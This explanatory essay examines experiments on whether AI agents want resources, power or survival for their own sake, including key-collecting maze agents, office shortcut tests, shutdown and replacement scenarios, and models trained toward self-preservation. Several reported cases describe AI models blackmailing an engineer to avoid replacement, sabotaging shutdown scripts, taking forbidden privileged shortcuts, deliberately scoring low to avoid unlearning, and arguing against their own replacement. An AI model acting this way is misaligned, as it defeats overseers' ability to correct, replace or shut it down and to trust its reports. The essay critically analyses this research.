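Whether this makes early knowledge a terminal goal depends on what would have satisfied the players. Mill's miser takes pleasure in having money, and nothing else would satisfy him. If the lottery players wanted only to escape an unpleasant wait, a shorter wait or a good distraction should have served them equally well, and the information was a means to comfort. An experimenter could test this by selling both early news and an equally effective distraction. A player who buys the news but not the distraction wants to know, not just to feel better. The players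 may also have bought the news out of habit, because asking early is usually useful.

### Stripping uses and matching payoffs

The chocolate and lottery experiments have a simple baseline. A person who understands the rules and wants chocolates only to eat has no reason to work for an eleventh, so the experimenter can measure the surplus by counting the extra chocolates. When payoffs are matched instead, the estimate of T is the difference between two large numbers, so an error in either number changes the estimate by the same amount. In the worked example, a principal who misjudged one gamble by 10 points in 145 could make a 15-point taste for control look like 5 or 25. Bartling and colleagues needed many principals and ten versions of the game to get a reliable average, and one principal's answers in one round would show little.

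Matching has the compensating advantage that participants don't have to believe anything is useless. A participant who suspects that the experimenter might hand out the leftover chocolates after all has a reason to earn more of them. Principals didn't have to believe that control was useless, because it did affect their earnings and the method subtracted that effect. Their situation was also natural, whereas a person may well wonder why anyone would offer useless earnings.

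The two methods differ in how well they answer the objection that a resource stripped of its uses is no longer the same resource. The objection is weak for chocolates, because the eleventh is as edible as the first and only the eater's appetite has run out. Early news about a lottery is likewise still news. The objection is stronger for control, because someone whose choices change nothing has no control. If Bartling and colleagues had let principals keep a title while a computer ran the project, the principals' indifference to the title would not have shown whether they wanted power. In the actual game, principals who stayed in charge chose the project and set its odds, so matching answers the objection.

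It also detects desires that stripping would miss. Some people may love control only where it matters, just as the coat owners in Korsgaard's example treasure a mink coat only because it is warm. Principals paid more for control when the stakes were higher, which fits such a desire.

Free reopening in the door game is a compromise between the two. The doors still worked, so they were real options, but the box made them redundant. This kept the baseline simple, because a player who saw the equivalence had no reason to switch more than someone whose doors stayed open. But players again had to understand and believe a rule, which is the weak point of that experiment.

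Matching is harder to apply to money. Bartling and colleagues could list everything that control would lead to, because their game had two projects, two players and a payoff for each result. An extra thousand dollars has more possible uses than an experimenter could write down as a gamble, and the person receiving it would also have to say how much each use was worth to them. To apply matching to such a resource, the experimenter first has to restrict its uses, for example by paying in credit at a single shop.

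## Tests that offer AI agents useless keys, budgets and permissions

An experimenter can control nearly every use a resource might have in a maze or a simulated office. Several groups have used this to offer AI agents resources that don't help with the assigned task. The agents sometimes took them, but habit or misunderstanding explains this at least as well as a desire for the resources for their own sake.

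### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play a maze game that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The player picks up any key it touches. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys had no chest to open.

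Reversing the numbers of keys and chests separates two goals that look alike in training. With four keys and eight chests, an agent that wants to open chests and an agent that wants keys will both collect all four keys, and the second will still open some chests along the way because there are so many. With eight keys and four chests, an agent that wants to open chests should stop at four keys, because fetching more only delays its reward. The trained agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which appear in a corner of the screen.

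The agent can't have collected spare keys for some other purpose, because they have no other use in the game. Collecting them also delayed its rewards. But the network had never seen a maze with spare keys, so nothing had taught it that a key could be useless. Nobody could tell it this either, because its only input is images of the game. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to collect keys because an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

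It is also unclear what it would mean for such a network to want keys, because one part of it chooses moves, another estimates how much reward is coming, and the two can suggest different goals. Langosco and colleagues compared them in CoinRun, where the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training. The estimates were highest when the agent stood at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, which suggests that it wanted to be at the wall. But when the researchers let the agent walk through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it wanted to go right instead.

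Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the key game to see how much experience of surplus keys an agent needs before it stops putting keys first. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent kept putting keys first until about a tenth of the mazes had surplus keys. Rare surpluses have little effect on training because an agent that fails completely in 1% of mazes loses only 1% of the maximum average score.

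The extra training doesn't show what the original agent wanted, because it may have corrected something like a false belief that keys always help or replaced a desire for keys with a desire to open chests. Andrade and Hackenberg's pigeons nearly stopped earning worthless tokens within a few sessions, but pigeons can learn during a test. The network stops learning when its training ends, so its persistence in collecting useless keys is weaker evidence of a terminal goal than a pigeon's persistence with worthless tokens would be.

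### A key with no door

A language model can at least read that a key is useless. Arghal and colleagues, who decoded GPT-OSS-20B's beliefs about mazes, also tested how it treats keys. The model could see the whole grid and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%. Of the moves that didn't follow a shortest route to the goal, 75% went toward the key.

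Such moves were rare. On average, 97.2% of the model's moves were on a shortest route, so only about 2 moves in 100 were unnecessary steps toward the key. The 75% is also hard to interpret because Arghal and colleagues don't report where the model's mistakes led in the same grid without a key. If an object is diagonally across open floor, two of the four moves bring the agent closer to it, so even random mistakes would go toward it about half the time.

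Again, the model probably didn't want the key for some other end, since the grid contained nothing else to unlock. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the instruction to take the shortest route. But the prompt still explained how keys and doors work after the door was removed, and it stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model may have followed that advice where it no longer applied. A tester could check by deleting the advice and leaving the key in the grid. If the model then ignored the key, the advice was probably the cause.

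Another grid had two equally short paths to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs. This is higher than the 17% in the grid without a door, but it doesn't show a stronger attraction to keys, because here the key required no detour. A model with even a very slight preference for keys could take that path every time, and a model with no preference could still take it by chance.

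A fair coin would rarely land heads 67 times in 100 tosses, but the model may favor one of two empty paths. It might, for example, tend to go right before it goes down. Arghal and colleagues also ran the same grid without the key, which could have settled this, but they don't report how often the model took the same path in those runs. They report that the squares visited with and without the key overlapped by only 65.6% on average, but the model's choices are partly random, so its routes could also differ between two runs of an identical grid.

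About a quarter of the model's moves in these grids were wrong, with or without the key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. Arghal and colleagues say the key lowered the success rate, but a difference of about four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

A tester could measure how many extra steps the model would take for the key by making the path with the key longer. Two routes between the same squares of a grid always differ by an even number of steps, so the smallest possible detour is two steps. If the preference disappeared at two steps, the key had been little more than a tiebreaker. If the model took ten extra steps for a useless key, that would show a much stronger preference, though habit could still explain it.

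### A permitted shortcut that stops helping

Budgets and permissions are closer than keys to what people worry about with AI agents. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten language models seven simulated office tasks, each with a choice between an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts gave the model a bigger budget or a more privileged account, and others kept a machine or process running. Each of the ten models did eight versions of every task three times, for 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

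| Rule on the shortcut | Other conditions | Runs in which models took it, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | None (the baseline) | 4 |
| Forbidden | Someone is monitoring the work | 6 |
| Vague | None | 14 |
| Forbidden | The task is critical | 4 |
| Forbidden | The task is critical and nothing carries over afterward | 3 |
| Allowed | None | 17 |
| Allowed | The shortcut doesn't help with the task | 1 |
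| Forbidden | The official procedure can't finish the task | 37 |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state the counts of 4 and 37, and the percentage differences they report imply the other six.

The two versions that allow the shortcut form a devaluation test, with the assigned task as the candidate end. Models took the shortcut in 8.1% of runs when it helped with the task and 0.5% when it didn't. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 18 cases of shortcut-taking had been equally likely to occur in either version, the version where it didn't help would have had one case or none only about once in 14,000 experiments. That figure assumes the cases are independent, which they may not be, since two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases across all versions.

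The models also seem to have taken the shortcut mainly to complete their task, judging by records of what they did and wrote. Three language models, one of which was also among the ten tested, reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed 83 as shortcuts aimed at the task. In 78 of the 83, the tested model had linked the shortcut to its assignment in writing, and in 74, it had tried the official procedure first. A model that wanted a bigger budget for its own sake would have had less reason to try that procedure.

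The one remaining case in the useless version looks like a mistaken attempt to complete the task with a shortcut. The three cases that the reviewing models didn't confirm all came from other versions, so this one is among the 83 shortcuts they judged to be aimed at the task. This interpretation depends on their judgments, which nobody has checked against human reviewers.

A more serious limitation is that the models seldom took the shortcut even when it was allowed and useful. They left it unused in 193 of 210 runs. They hardly needed it, because they completed 98.9% of tasks when the official procedure worked. With use already so low, making the shortcut useless couldn't reduce it much. A more informative test would block the official procedure, allow the shortcut and vary only whether it helps. Models would probably take a useful shortcut more often under those conditions, so any drop in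 use when it stopped helping would be easier to detect.

There were also too few runs to show much about any one model. Each model did only 21 runs of the useless version, and a model that took useless shortcuts 10% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of taking none. Only three of the seven tasks offered a resource, according to the categories on Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' project website, so each model had just nine chances to take a useless resource.

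The shortcut was useless only for the assigned task, so if the models had kept taking it, they might have been pursuing some other goal. They almost stopped taking it, which counts against a strong desire for the resource itself and against any other strong goal it could serve. But a model trained to use no more access than its job requires would also leave a useless shortcut alone, whatever else it wanted.

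Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when they could also complete the task by reporting that they were stuck. It also fell to 4 of 18 when they were reminded to report problems instead of breaking the rules, although a report didn't count as completing the task in that version. The first drop therefore doesn't establish that the models took the shortcut only to complete the task. They may have taken it less often in both versions simply because they were told that stopping was acceptable.

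### Power that stays useful

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven language models for power-seeking without making power useless. Each model managed a Linux computer and received ten maintenance tasks in a row. Each did ten such runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. A model counted as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required.

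A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues estimate rates from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to about 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge hadn't flagged, and the researchers assumed the rest were harmless. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 1% of the unflagged tasks, the total would be about 67 instead of 40.

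The 40 confirmed cases provide little evidence about terminal goals. Azarm and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which extra power would be useful but not necessary, so an agent that wanted power only as a means had a reason to take it. Extra power was also useful for later work, because all ten tasks took place on the same computer and the models could see the names of upcoming tasks from the start. A model that gave itself wider access during the second task might have wanted it for the seventh.

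The low rate is more informative. In the formula V = T + p × E, a rational agent leaves power alone only if V is less than the downside of taking it. Power was useful in this experiment, so p × E was above zero, and T must also have been less than the downside. A test that leaves a resource useful can therefore give evidence against a strong terminal desire for it, though not good evidence for one. The inference fails if the agent didn't notice the opportunity. The downside also includes any risk of getting caught, so a model that expected its operators to read the logs might leave power alone despite wanting it quite strongly.

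The judge may also have missed weak desires. Azarm and colleagues adjusted it not to flag unneeded administrator rights when using them was standard practice. This makes sense if the aim is to find alarming behavior, but Turner's argument predicts much the same behavior, with an agent habitually taking a little more than it needs "just in case." To check that the judge could detect power-seeking at all, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges and ignore signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can recognize blatant cases, but it might still miss subtle ones.

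Some of the apparent power-seeking was confusion. After finishing a task, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes started the next one on the list without waiting for instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. In one run it made up a data-processing job and installed software for it. The judge counted this as unauthorized modification of the computer, although the model seems to have mistaken the work for part of its assignment. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that a separate category for such errors would have lowered Gemini's score.

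The rate also rose with difficulty, with the judge flagging 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This would fit with models reaching for extra power when they struggle. Similarly, the models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took the most shortcuts when the official procedure couldn't finish the task. But a longer task also gives a model more chances to do something the judge will flag, and more time to get confused.

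A fairly small change would turn SysAdmin into a devaluation test. The researchers could run each task on a fresh computer, tell the model that nothing carries over, and compare the results with those from the shared computer. If a model takes extra access for use in later tasks, it should stop doing so on the fresh computers. But it might continue if it takes the access to get through the current task, so the researchers would also need tasks where extra access doesn't help.

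### Money with nothing to buy

Published tests that offer AI agents useless money or compute are very hard to find. Nobody seems to have offered a real agent anything like the sixty useless processors. In the closest recent experiment with money, the money was still fully spendable.

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 language-model agents earn wages, run businesses and set prices in a simulation of the Lakeside area of Pokhara, Nepal. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. After 311 time steps, these 20 agents still held 96.7% of the money. The researchers estimate that the agents spent only 3% to 4% of it, which is statistically indistinguishable from spending none.

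A miser would keep the money, but so would an agent that was saving for later, saw nothing worth buying or never thought about its balance. The agents were also given the money, and keeping money is weaker evidence of wanting it than working for it. A habit formed over the simulated weeks is a less likely explanation, because deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Switching to a different language model affected all of these outcomes, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

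Researchers could use the same simulated town to test whether agents keep working for useless money. They could permanently close every shop to some of the agents, prevent them from giving money away, and tell them about both restrictions. Other agents would keep their access to the shops for comparison. An agent with useless wages might still go to work because it was given the role of a waiter, so the researchers would also need a third group with the same jobs and no pay. If the agents with useless wages worked no more than the unpaid ones, the money wasn't keeping them at work.

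## Tests in which survival serves no purpose

A tester can make money useless by closing the shops, but there is no equally simple way to make survival useless. An agent has to exist to act, so nearly every goal it could still advance gives it a reason to survive. These include goals it will only acquire later, and no tester can list them all.

A tester can make survival irrelevant to an agent's goals by limiting what the agent can do if it keeps running, or by ensuring that the same things happen without it.

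Pigeons can learn from experience that their tokens buy nothing. An agent has to rely on the tester's assurance that its shutdown will do no harm, because it can't learn this by being shut down.

It is also unclear what a language model would count as surviving. A shutdown may end a running program but leave the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, on a disk, so somebody can start the model again. A model that allows the shutdown may think it is losing nothing, so its compliance may be weak evidence of whether it wants to survive.

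### Finished tasks, successors and guarantees

One way to try to remove an agent's practical reason to survive is to wait until its task is finished. Once the invoice agent has submitted its last sorted invoice, it no longer needs to survive for that task. But it may still want to survive so that it can correct a mistake somebody finds later, answer questions from staff or sort next month's batch.

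The tester can also provide a successor that will pursue the same ends at least as well as the agent would. This works even for ends the tester has never thought of, as long as the successor shares them. Survival can still serve a purpose, though, because the agent may know things about its users that the successor would have to learn again, and because some ends require the agent in person. For example, a father who promised to watch his daughter's school play can't keep that promise by sending someone else, even someone who would pay closer attention.

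The biggest difficulty is that the agent may distrust its successor. Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 and the successor's would be worth 102, but the agent thinks there is a 3% chance that the successor has other goals and would achieve nothing. Handing over is then worth 0.97 × 102, or about 98.9, so the agent has a reason to stay even if it doesn't value its own existence. If the successor is better by a fraction g, the agent has this reason whenever it puts the chance of failure above g/(1 + g), which is about 2% for a successor that is 2% better and 33% for one that is 50% better. A tester should therefore offer a successor that is much better than the agent.

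Anthropic described such a successor in a 2025 test of Claude Opus 4, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The model had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It made this threat more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, which suggests that part of its motive was instrumental. But it still made the threat in 84% of runs when the emails described a more capable successor with the same values.

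The model may have wanted to survive for its own sake, or it may not have believed the emails. Anthropic had also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, which encouraged it to look for reasons to stay. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about a later study of 16 models. In that study, only harmful action preserved the model's goals, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

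Finally, the tester can guarantee the outcome, for example by hiring a contractor to finish a bridge that the agent wants built. The agent then has to trust the guarantee instead of a successor, and it may have other ends, such as the next bridge. A tester can combine the methods by waiting until the task is done and leaving any later work to a successor.

### Judging the same upgrade from both sides

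In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another. Each scenario lists both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the new system's average is up to five percentage points higher. Each model judges every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times.

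The *self-preservation rate* is the percentage of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, and recommends the replacement when it plays the replacement. Honest caution doesn't raise the rate, because a model that is cautious because a one-point gain isn't worth the trouble of switching should recommend keeping the current system in both roles.

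The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%. A model that chose at random each time would score 25%, so a rate of 20% or 30% means little by itself. Reversals were most common when the new system was less than two points better. Models in the deployed role often brought up switching costs the scenario hadn't mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

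Migliarini and colleagues also had models compare the two systems as a neutral evaluator. In this role, models often kept the old system when the gap was small, but as the gap grew they switched to the new one sooner than they did when playing the deployed system. Models playing the replacement mostly agreed with the neutral verdict, but three of the models agreed with it less than half the time when playing the deployed system. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the reversals come mainly from the deployed system resisting replacement, and less from the replacement overselling itself.

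Their figures for one of those three, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, weaken this conclusion. As the replacement, it recommended itself in 99% of scenarios and agreed with the neutral verdict in about 87%. The neutral evaluator must therefore have favored the replacement in roughly 87% of scenarios, and a model that always recommended itself, whatever the scores, would have agreed with it just as often. As the deployed system, Qwen3-30B-Instruct recommended the replacement in only 23% of scenarios. This is much further from the neutral figure, but as the replacement it could exceed that figure by only about 13 percentage points, and it did so by about 12.

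In another version, the deployed system was a known security risk that produced malicious or vulnerable code more often than its replacement. The six models tested still had self-preservation rates of 31% to 78%. The rate was higher than in the ordinary version for three models and lower for the other three.

The researchers also told two versions of Qwen3-30B that the new system was the old one with some further training, known as fine-tuning. The rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% in the version without extended reasoning and from 33.2% to 16.7% in the version with it. The second drop is uncertain, because that model's ordinary rate had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. Migliarini and colleagues think the models resist a break in identity. But an agent that cares only about its work also has more reason to trust a fine-tuned version of itself, so the drops don't show that the models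 wanted to survive.

### Wanting to survive or playing a part

The models may have reversed their advice because their instructions gave them a part to play, not because they wanted to survive. Some instructions told them to speak as the system described. A salesman who changes jobs may likewise praise his firm's product in May and a competitor's in June. In one reasoning text, a model conceded that the new system was better on every test, then wrote, "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention." It seems to have been looking for arguments to support a position it had been assigned.

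The neutral role can't show whether models reverse their advice to avoid being replaced or because they were given a side to argue for, since it removes both the threat and the side. The test also needs a role with a side but no threat, such as a spokesperson for the company that sells the current system. If models reversed their advice just as often when they played spokespeople for that company and for the one selling the replacement, the original result could be explained without a wish to survive.

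Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers also suggest that a model's role can affect its advice even if it has no wish to survive. In 23.7% of scenarios it recommended the other system in both roles, which the other models with published breakdowns almost never did. When Migliarini and colleagues had models answer as themselves, with real test scores, Sonnet 4.5 also accepted replacement by systems with worse scores. A model that always recommends the other system gets a self-preservation rate of zero regardless of the evidence, and Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5's low rate may partly reflect too much deference.

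More reasoning reduced the reversals, with GPT-OSS-20B's rate falling from 69.8% with little reasoning to 54.8% with a medium amount and 37.9% with a lot. Hsee's volunteers similarly stopped earning too many jokes once they thought about how many they wanted. Reasoning should weaken a strong terminal desire less than it weakens a habit of arguing for one's assigned side, but a model that reasons longer may also realize that it is being tested.

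Distrust could produce reversals too. An agent may know its own goals better than another system's, so it could sensibly trust itself in whichever role it has. This would explain why reversals were most common when the new system was only slightly better, since a small doubt is then enough to outweigh the gain. It would also fit the finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering as itself, accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures choices, not the motives behind them.

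### Shutdown during a math task

Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, reported in 2025 that some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The models were partway through a series of math problems when they were told that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown.

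Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in July 2025 with Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately. It did so in 7% of runs. When they warned it in its instructions that a shutdown notice might appear and told it to comply, it complied in 84% of runs. When they added that this took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied in every run when they told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs.

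In all of these versions, the model still had unfinished work. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also ran a version that used the original instructions but requested the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. This version is a devaluation test of survival, with the math task as the candidate end. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and each of the other two models complied in all 500 of its runs. If runs are independent, Gemini's true rate of resistance in this situation is probably below 0.3%.

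The result counts against a strong terminal desire to survive, but a weak one could remain. A model that slightly wanted to go on existing might want even more to follow the instruction to shut down. The models may also not have believed the threat was real. In 33% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply in the original experiment, it expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that a mild preference for survival is possible and that this setup is too noisy to measure it.

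Palisade agreed that the models were largely trying to complete their task and said it had never claimed that they had a general wish to survive. But it disagreed that clearer instructions were enough to stop the resistance. In its own follow-up tests, they reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their setup and found that it worked less well than theirs, which they took as further evidence that small differences in instructions have large effects.

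A reader objected in the comments on their post that a model can realize that survival helps with its task and still decide that an explicit instruction matters more. On this view, the model had an instrumental reason to survive, but clear instructions outweighed it. That is a fair point about safety, because the same reasoning could reappear wherever nobody has thought to forbid its results. But it concerns survival as a means, so it doesn't make a terminal desire to survive any more likely.

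A better test would keep obedience from influencing the agent's choice. After the invoice agent finishes its work, the tester could tell it that the company has no preference and let it choose whether its program keeps running for another day on a machine cut off from everything else. To keep running, it would have to give up five correctly sorted invoices. In separate runs, the tester would offer to keep either a simple clock program or another AI model running if the agent gave up the same number of invoices. An agent that gives up invoices to keep itself running, but not to keep the clock running, might want to survive.

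The offer involving another model is needed because an agent may dislike shutdowns in general. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and the researchers suggest that this may reflect an aversion to harming other agents. An agent with that aversion should also give something up to prevent the other model's shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) also has separate scenarios for shutting down the model itself and another process.

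### Scoring badly to avoid retraining

Gerson and Aditya investigated a case in which models seemed to protect themselves by failing a test on purpose. They told DeepSeek R1 that they wanted to find out whether it could be deployed or needed more training. The model then read in a file that if it scored above 50% on some arithmetic questions, it would not be deployed and would undergo *unlearning*, which is training that removes abilities. R1 can score close to 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less.

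R1's reasoning suggested a more ordinary motive. The model often quoted the sentence about whether it could be deployed and concluded that the user wanted it to score low enough for deployment. Gerson and Aditya therefore removed the sentence and made the file longer. In one version, they also labeled the part about consequences as being for developers only, and R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5%. In another, they moved that part to a list of past changes at the bottom of the file, with a note that the policy still applied, and the rate fell to 4.2%, which is close to how often R1 does badly when it is trying to do well. The same changes reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to 0%.

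Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's intent fully explains the low scores, but their changes may have done more than clear up the confusion. The label in the first version also told models to ignore the consequences, and the second version made the consequences easier to overlook. A model that wanted to avoid unlearning would still score well if it hadn't noticed the threat. To rule this out, a tester could look only at runs where the model's reasoning mentions the threat, or keep the consequences prominent and state plainly that the user wants the highest score the model can get.

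### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from older models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehavior in its original blackmail tests. Fiora Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones, particularly older Claude models. She suspects that the newer ones have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company that makes them. Neither change shows that a terminal desire has weakened, because training can teach a model not to blackmail people or complain about retirement without changing its other goals.

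In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case from ordinary work, according to *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. An internal model assisting a researcher read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new setup.

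The notes would have helped whoever took over, which suggests that the model cared about the work. But the move allowed the model to continue, so it never had to accept its own end. Survival was also useful because the model still had a job to do. OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams said the behavior wasn't misaligned, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

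Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes self-preserving behavior in AI agents to the pursuit of goals rather than to a survival instinct. This may well be right, but experiments in which survival is useful can't establish it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* is more cautious, concluding that the two studies of self-preservation it reviews can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler responses to how the researchers set up the scenarios.

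### Models trained to preserve themselves

When a model shuts down without protest in a test, the tester needs to know whether the test would have detected a model that wanted to survive. Chemists check a test by running it on a *positive control*, a sample known to contain the substance the test is meant to detect. For survival, the equivalent would be a model deliberately trained to value its own existence.

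de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained small models that might serve. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on answers in which an AI model treats its continued operation as worth preserving. Another AI model then talked to it for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge scored its self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the trained model was a university help-desk assistant during a move to new accounts. The user repeatedly asked for just a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available throughout the move. The judge gave it an 8.

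These models aren't yet good positive controls, because their training answers defended survival mostly as a way to preserve knowledge of users and unfinished work. A model trained on these answers may have learned to value those things, or just to recite the arguments. A tester could check by telling the model that the work is complete and that a successor has all its notes. If the model then stops arguing for its survival, it probably learned an instrumental goal. If it continues, it may have a terminal goal or may be repeating a script, and penalizing it for continuing would help to distinguish the two.

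The comparison models have a similar flaw. De la Fuente and Conmy trained some of them on answers that left out the first-person reasons for survival but still recommended keeping the AI running and mentioned practical losses. A tester would also need a model trained to value only its tasks, to check that the test doesn't give false alarms.

Training can also make a control unreliable. Training the small model on reasons rewritten by GPT-4.1 produced stronger self-preservation than training it on reasons it had rewritten itself, but also lowered its accuracy more on difficult science questions. A model that reasons less well may not understand that its survival has become useless, so it may keep trying to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

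*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) comes closer to a proper pair of controls. Altman built simple agents that move around a grid, some with survival as a terminal goal and others with it only as a means. Altman then told the two kinds apart with 100% accuracy, using a statistic borrowed from quantum physics that measures how closely the parts of an agent's internal state depend on one another. Nobody knows whether this would work for a large language model.

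Altman argues that behavior can't reliably distinguish an agent that wants survival for its own sake from one that wants it only as a means. That is true where survival is useful to both, but where it is useless, only the first agent should give something up to continue. A tester could train language models to differ in this way by rewarding one for staying on even when it has nothing to do, and the other only for completing tasks. Training several versions of the first model with different strengths of desire to survive would show how weak a desire the test can detect.
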